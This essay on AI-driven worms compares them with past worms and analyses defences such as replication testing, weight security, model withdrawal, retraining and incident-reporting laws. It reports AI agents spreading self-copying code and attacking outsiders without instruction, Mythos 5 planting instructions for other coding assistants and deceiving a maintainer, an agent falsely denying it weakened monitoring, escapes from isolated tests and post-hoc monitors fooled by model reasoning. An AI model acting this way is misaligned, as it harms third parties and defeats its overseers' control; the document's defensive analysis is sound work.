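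The Morris worm multiplied too fast because of a rule in its program, which analysts could find by reading a single copy. A model's parameters contain no such rule. When restarted from the same point, the internal research model sometimes stopped but usually didn't, and a reminder that worked at one step was much less effective three steps later. Analysts can at most estimate how often a model will behave a certain way, and to do that they need access to the model and many reruns.

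Responders to an AI-driven worm can't rely on the model's account of itself, whether or not a criminal launched the worm. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one set of questions, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private. Anthropic's July verdict relied on what its models had written about their own beliefs, and the company later regretted that.

Morris wanted his worm to spread but not to crash anything. The responders of 1988 therefore already faced damage that nobody had intended, and they managed without knowing why it had happened. Morris did write the code that copied the worm, though, so his purpose explained why it was on other people's machines. In the three-agent experiment, the people wanted a program in Rust, Go or TypeScript. That explains why an agent might want to protect its work, but not why it chose malware over a message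 to its user. The missing explanation matters more to police and intelligence agencies than to engineers.

Cleaning the affected machines may not end attacks by an AI model, because it does not change the model. The Morris worm was gone once administrators had removed it and closed the holes, and its author wasn't going to write another. AISI stopped its agents within an hour, but still had to work with GitHub to remove what they had left there, because other agents could pick it up. An ordinary clean-up can include that work, but the same model may attack again in a later run. Irregular's exercises led four different Claude models into real systems over several months, and Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs.

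Copies of a model also tend to make the same choices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project exactly the same name. Older worms spread well because many machines ran the same flawed software. Similarly, if thousands of companies use the same model, their copies may share a flaw in judgement, which could cause trouble in many places at once without anything passing between them.

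**The source may not be an enemy.** This was already true of some past worms. Morris was a graduate student with accounts at three universities, and NotPetya arrived in an update from a legitimate software company, though that company was itself a victim. In the 2026 cases, the attacks came from a government institute and from companies whose products the victims might well have been using. Blocking the source could cut off a supplier that also holds the logs the victim needs.

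That dependence can work well or badly. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July and notified the victims three days later, while Australia waited about three months to hear about Medicare. The Record reports that the disclosures raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. An enemy would not have notified the victims at all, so in this respect they are better off than WannaCry's victims were. They still have to rely on a company to investigate itself, at least until an outsider such as METR gets access.

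The assumption about cleaning matters most of the four in practice. Network teams can cope with unpredictable behaviour and an unknown motive, as they did in 1988, if the clean-up lasts. But it may not last if the model that caused the outbreak is still running for other customers.

### Would ordinary security have been enough?

Many security engineers would say that none of this requires a theory of what models want. People had told the agents to hack something, switched off the usual safeguards and left a way out. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* says, roughly, that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy to set up to run an attack, so the first defence is to restrict internet access.

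A laboratory that can fix only one thing this week should fix the network. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened on a properly isolated network, and that the filters on its released model Fable 5 would have blocked the three it studied in depth. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise. AISI defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, but it still holds that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves (AISI 2026).

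Isolation and monitoring can fail, so they are not a complete answer. OpenAI isolated its test, but the models found a way through that its engineers had not known about. A monitor is also not a fully separate safeguard if it reads the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tried a new set of monitors that review transcripts afterwards, and they would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the model's reasoning led them to classify the whole episode as a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

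The risk of an escape is the chance that a test has a way out multiplied by the chance that the model takes it. The laboratory imagined in the section on criminal law runs 10,000 tests a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of an escape. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one test in 1,000 has a way out and that the model takes it a fifth of the time. (Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in nine of AISI's 43 runs, which is also about a fifth.) That gives the 1 in 5,000 chance, or two escapes a year. If engineers remove nine in ten of the ways out, the laboratory can expect one escape every five years. A model that takes them a tenth as often would give the same result. Both changes together would reduce that to one escape every fifty years.

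Outside a laboratory, engineers may not be able to change the first number. An agent that books travel or maintains a company's software needs the Internet or control of a server to do its job. The agents in the three-agent experiment used access they were supposed to have. Engineers can still restrict what such an agent may do, but they can't remove all of its access, so safety also depends on how it uses the access it keeps. The chance of an attack is presumably far lower when nobody has asked the agent to hack anything. Anthropic expects these behaviours to be unlikely in ordinary use, and its very large search found no more serious cases. But that search mostly covered tests and training, not customers' conversations.

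The agents pursued their assigned tasks, but nobody told them to deceive a maintainer, so the objection that they were only following instructions is incomplete. The ability to find steps that nobody assigned is also what makes these agents useful for long tasks. Another objection, that they were honestly confused, is a fair defence for a model that has been misinformed about its surroundings, and it fits parts of the record. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because the model judged the same evidence very differently outside the run. Even if confusion explained everything, the developer would have to establish that before knowing what to change.

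So the objection is right about containment for every kind of AI worm, because isolation, narrow permissions and quick disconnection work whether or not anyone understands the model. But it doesn't justify leaving the model alone after it spreads without being told to, because closing one route doesn't remove the model's tendency to look for another.

### When a criminal launches the worm

The other strong objection is that if a criminal launched a worm to spread, the model's aims aren't needed to explain why it spread. This is right for a worm like the one in Toronto, running an open-weight model on stolen machines. A perfectly obedient model would make such a worm worse. Defenders need to know what the worm can do and how to cut it off, and police need to find the operator. Investigating the model's alignment would help them little and might waste time during an outbreak.

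The model's behaviour can still matter here, because an operator may lose control of how far the worm spreads, as Morris did. Someone might order a worm to stay inside one company and find that it spreads further after a few days of its own activity. The fading reminders in Anthropic's test make that plausible, though nobody tested them on a worm. Defenders who find a limit in a captured copy's instructions should therefore not count on the worm obeying it.

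The objection mostly holds for a prompt-borne worm too, since the attacker chooses the goal. But the model's tendency to follow strangers' instructions is still for its developer to address, because cleaning one company's mailboxes would leave every other assistant that uses the model just as easy to infect. The AISI incident also blurs the line between attacks that people direct and attacks that a model starts, because Mythos 5 planted instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. If those instructions had begun to spread, they would have looked like a criminal's work, even though a model had written them without being told to.

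The objection does not apply when an AI worm spreads without being told to, because no criminal's aim could explain it. Responders may not know at first whether someone instructed the worm to spread, which is another reason to save the logs before wiping a machine.

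## Responses aimed at the model and its developer

An AI model usually has a known developer, which decides how to train it, who may use it and when to withdraw it. This allows several responses that were not possible with past worms. Nobody could have tested Code Red for dangerous tendencies before its release, for example, or asked its author to take it back. These responses matter most when a model spreads without being instructed to, because cleaning up infected machines leaves the model unchanged.

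### Testing whether a model can copy itself

The best-known test of self-replication is RepliBench, which Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four jobs: getting money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families, and the main score is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten tries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9 families.

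If the tries are independent, a model that succeeds on only 6.7% of them can score 50% on this measure. That standard is reasonable for a worm, which can keep trying, though it would be lenient for an office assistant.

The models tested in RepliBench struggled to pass the identity checks that cloud companies require of new customers, and to set up copies that would last. The identity checks hardly matter to an AI-driven worm, because it takes over computers instead of renting them. RepliBench is therefore a better guide to an agent that rents hardware for its own copies than to a worm like the one in Toronto.

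Developers have been moving away from treating a model's ability to replicate itself as a trigger for action. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required stronger safeguards once a model succeeded at half of a list of autonomy tasks. In October 2024 the company replaced this with a checkpoint that led only to further testing and preparation. The new policy set thresholds only for AI research and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and listed hacking as an ability to investigate. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had a threshold for models that could rent hardware and sustain copies of themselves on it, but the February 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed replication as a subject for research, without a threshold. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had thresholds for hacking, which a model that could run a worm might well cross, but under these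 versions of the three companies' policies, a high score for replication alone would not have stopped a release.

The Toronto team thinks that tests have also underrated small models. Guan and colleagues distinguish a model's knowledge from how well it makes decisions. In their example, a small model finds a database flaw in a web server but can't write the exact text needed to exploit it. If the harness supplies that text, the model can finish the attack. Small models also lose track of passwords they have found and repeat failed attacks, and a good harness helps with these problems too.

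The team offers this as a hypothesis. They did not rerun the earlier tests with their own harness, so nobody knows how much the scores would have risen. But their worm's success is good evidence that a model can look weak in a test and still be dangerous with better software around it. A test result can also go out of date, since somebody may write a better harness after the developer has published the model. Testers could allow for this by using the strongest harness they can get and leaving a margin below the danger level. They can't use the Toronto team's harness, because the team is withholding it.

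Replication tests are relevant to any AI-driven worm, whether or not a person launches it, because the worm must be able to copy itself either way. Measuring whether a model would spread without being told to takes separate tests of behaviour, such as AISI's simulated hacking exercises. For a prompt-borne worm, the developer also has to test how readily the model obeys and repeats text from strangers.

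### Keeping the weights from thieves

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters or logs, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes weights as valuable targets for attackers, including well-funded governments. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees.

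Model weights are large files, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun doing this. At 10 megabits per second, the limit that Kristoff used on campus machines during Slammer, a one-terabyte file would take just over nine days to copy. That gives a security team time to notice, whether the thief is an employee, a foreign spy or the model itself, provided that the thief has no other way to get the data out.

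Weight security would make it harder for an operator to build a worm around a stolen frontier model (one of the most advanced), and harder for a model to copy itself out without being told to. A stolen frontier model would still need a lot of hardware, so a criminal might run it on one rented cluster and have the worm send its queries there. Defenders could then look for the cluster. Weight security does not protect against prompt-borne worms, which use models that are already in place. It also would not have stopped the agents in Anthropic's three-agent experiment, because their self-copying code did not need to include the model.

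The law requires little so far. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from theft by outsiders or insiders. It sets no minimum standard, so a developer with weak security could comply by describing it accurately.

### Deciding whether to publish

A developer can't take back weights it has published, any more than weights that have been stolen. If it keeps the weights, it can start with a few users and widen access later. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it held back Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding software flaws (Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model decides on access only once, without knowing what harnesses people will build for the model.

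Users can also train the safeguards out of an open-weight model, so testing it with the safeguards intact reveals little about what criminals could do with it. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained them to be as good as possible at hacking and biology. The models still fell short of OpenAI's threshold for high risk. This is the right kind of test for a release that the developer cannot reverse, though Guan and colleagues' point about harnesses applies to it too.

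Open weights have advantages for defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can study it in ways a commercial service does not allow. The usual argument for publishing a particular model is that criminals can already download one nearly as good, so one more adds little risk. That is often right about a single release, but the same argument can justify every release in a series, each slightly more capable than the last. A developer could compare its model with those available a year ago as well as with recent rivals.

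Holding back weights mainly affects operator-launched worms, because an operator can't run a worm on captured machines without putting weights there. It also lets the developer counter prompt-borne worms by updating the model that everyone is using.

### The June 2026 order

Withdrawing a model is simpler in one way than recalling a car. All copies of a model share the same faults, and if they run on the developer's servers, the developer can replace them all without contacting owners. The United States government forced a withdrawal of this kind in June 2026.

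Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

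| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government orders it to cut off foreign nationals, and all users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The government did not publish the order or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about computer chips for China, but never one so broad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the department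 had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model.

The trouble began when Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable's safeguards. They had gotten Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, since weaker models could find the same flaws and all eight that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government has published no evidence that would let outsiders judge between its position and Anthropic's.

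The remedy was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as an uneasy truce. When the order ended, the Commerce Secretary wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

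The speed of the withdrawal is encouraging. One letter to one company made two models unavailable everywhere, apparently within hours, whereas the defenders against Conficker needed weeks to get a hundred registries to cooperate. An AI-driven worm that relied on Fable 5 would have lost its model that evening. But security teams that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws also lost access, and they might need it badly in an outbreak. An order that exempted approved defenders from the start would have been better, and the partial release on 26 June suggests that this was possible.

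The order is a less encouraging example of how to fix a model. It concerned what people could make Fable do, and the new classifier did not change the model itself. About four weeks after the order ended, Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project during AISI's exercise without being told to. Nothing in the public record of the June dispute suggests that the government or Anthropic had been looking for this kind of behaviour. A classifier can block a model's reckless actions as well as a criminal's requests, but the model is just as reckless when somebody switches the classifier off, as testers often do.

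A developer also needs a safe model to fall back on. Fable's blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which attacked outsiders much less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated exercises. Going back one more version would have brought back Opus 4.7, which had itself broken into a real company's database. Withdrawing a model also does not remove programs it has already released. If an agent has written ordinary self-copying code, that code will keep spreading, and defenders will have to treat it like any other worm.

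California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the ability to switch their models off. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 draft of a later bill, SB 53, only required developers to disclose whether they had that ability. The final law's list of what a safety framework must cover does not mention it.

### Finding the cause in training

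After withdrawing a model, the developer has to find out what went wrong. Analysts can usually work this out for a worm by reading its code, but the developer of a model first has to reproduce the behaviour and measure how often it happens. The developer can then run versions saved at different stages of training to see when the behaviour appeared, and look at what the training rewarded at that stage. To confirm a suspected cause, the developer has to change that part of the training, train again and see whether the behaviour becomes rarer.

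OpenAI faced a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because the new model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company traced the fault partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened another reward that limited flattery. Each change had looked reasonable by itself. The case was relatively easy because millions of users could see the flattery and OpenAI had replaced the previous version only days earlier. A model's tendency to attack outsiders may appear only in rare circumstances and may have developed over months of training.

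It is also hard to confirm that a rare behaviour has been fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attacks an outsider once in every 1,000 long tasks. The developer retrains it and then sees no attacks in 1,000 test runs. Even if the retraining had changed nothing, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no attacks. The developer would need about 3,000 runs without an attack to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, the model may have learned to recognise the tests rather than to stop attacking outsiders, so the developer would also want to run tests that look like ordinary work and search records of real use for attacks.

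Outsiders can do only part of this analysis. AISI's researchers, for example, could not check their explanation of Mythos 5's behaviour without the model's training records. A CERT can analyse a worm and publish its findings without help from the worm's author, but it will need the developer's help to find out why a commercial model spread.

Retraining is the main remedy for uninstructed spread because it is the only one meant to change what the model does when nobody is blocking it. It can also help against prompt-borne worms by making the model less willing to obey instructions in an email, though no training has yet eliminated this weakness. It helps against an operator-launched worm only if the operator depends on the developer's service.

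### Duties to report

Developers can't fix, and governments can't respond to, incidents they never hear about. Three laws now require AI developers to report some of them:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | Generally those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
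| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| If lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The 24-hour reports in California and New York go to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. The difference matters because a worm that doubled every two days would grow almost threefold in 72 hours and about 180-fold in 15 days.

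The two state laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same four ways. A developer must report if:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
3. loss of control of a model causes death or injury; or
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

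"Catastrophic" here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

The list does not include uninstructed spread. A model that copied itself to a thousand machines would trigger a report if someone was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the model had deceived its developer while escaping, but probably not otherwise. In the hard case from the start of this history, where an agent spread a program across three companies' networks to finish a calculation, the developer would have nothing to report in either state. Mythos 5's fake accounts would not have counted either, because the model was deceiving a stranger, not its developer. OpenAI's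 agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring comes closer to counting, but the company could argue that this did not make a catastrophe more likely.

The European rules cover more incidents. They define a "serious incident" to include serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum number of victims. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act asks developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and it expressly includes a model copying out its own weights. A developer that has signed the code would probably have to report an escaped model even if it hurt nobody. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the hard case, because the agent spread a program and did not copy its own weights.

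Under all of these laws, a worm that used a covered model and did enough harm would trigger a report, whether an operator launched it or it spread through prompts. The bigger gap is in which models the laws cover. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with 27 billion parameters would need over 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, many times what developers have reported using for models of that size. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's demonstration, is therefore almost certainly exempt in both states. SB 53 encourages reports about such models but does not require them, and its preamble says that smaller models may require another law later.

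Developers seldom publish their computing totals, so it is not always clear which ones are covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found that only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have passed the threshold by late January. More have surely passed it by now.

Reporting an incident to the state does not automatically lead to a warning. California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general may pass reports on, and New York's office may share them with other agencies, but the reports are exempt from public records laws, and the provisions on sharing them do not require anyone to alert a CERT or the victims. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, which are small sums for a leading AI company. The laws should at least produce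 some official numbers, which nobody had the job of collecting in 1988. California's first annual report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going well beyond reporting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and control over the general pace of progress. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. Amodei opposes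 a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Some of these measures would help with uninstructed spread. Evaluators with an employee's access could see the training records that AISI lacked. The waiting period would give a developer time to find a fault before the faulty model helped train its successor. Anthropic took six weeks to correct its first verdict on its July incidents, so a 60-day wait would have been just long enough if the investigation had started on the first day. Outside testing could also show that a model was unusually useful to someone planning a worm.

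Developers' own plans differ most on the power to block a release. Under the framework Anthropic published in June, the government could stop or reverse a release that failed its tests, but the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block one, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. An evaluator without that power can still embarrass a company, but a company racing its rivals may release the model anyway.

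David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a giant with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $10 million audit (an invented figure) would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, and half the revenue of one that brings in $20 million.

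A revenue threshold would answer much of the objection about cost. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could do the same. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and modify. Experimental worms have run on models of this kind. Covering these models would burden the small companies Sacks has in mind, but exempting them would leave out the models best suited to a worm. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by requiring only a cheap, standard replication test before anyone publishes a model's weights, and reserving full audits for models that score high on it.

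Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responded to Amodei's first essay, in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it stood to gain from rules that slowed everyone down. This is a good reason to have somebody else write the rules, but a weaker reason to reject outside testing, which would take power away from Anthropic as well as its rivals.

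The June order also shows the danger that a government may use such a power badly. Two days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's call for unsafe releases to be "blocked or reversed". When the government then blocked a release, Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall and that the process was neither transparent nor based on technical facts. Just Security also reports speculation that the administration singled out the company after its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei's call and Anthropic's objection are consistent, since one can want a power to exist and still want rules for it. A law could require the government to publish its standard, give its evidence to the developer and defend the order before a judge within days. During an outbreak, the order could take effect before the hearing.

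### Models that nobody can take back

All these measures depend on a developer that obeys the law and still controls its model. Guan and colleagues call central safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to a worm like theirs, which runs an open-weight model on stolen machines. A government could order websites to stop offering the model, but existing copies would still work. The developer could retrain the model and publish a safer version, but a criminal running the worm would have no reason to install it. Patching often failed in the past because owners neglected to update their machines, and this criminal would refuse to update on purpose. Reporting laws wouldn't help much either, because the developer has no log of what the criminal's copy is doing.

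The same is true of a developer in a country that ignores these rules, or a criminal who trains a small model privately. International agreements could help with the first case, but they would not retrieve weights people had already downloaded.

Testing can still give defenders some warning. If small models acquire an ability some months after large ones do, as Zhou and Freeman expect for replication, defenders can test this year's large models to forecast what criminals will be able to run on stolen hardware next year. The developer of a published model can also tell CERTs what hardware it needs, what its requests look like on a network and what text defenders could plant to confuse it. The developer cannot update a copy on a criminal's machine, so any weakness defenders find in that copy will remain unless the criminal retrains it or switches to another model.
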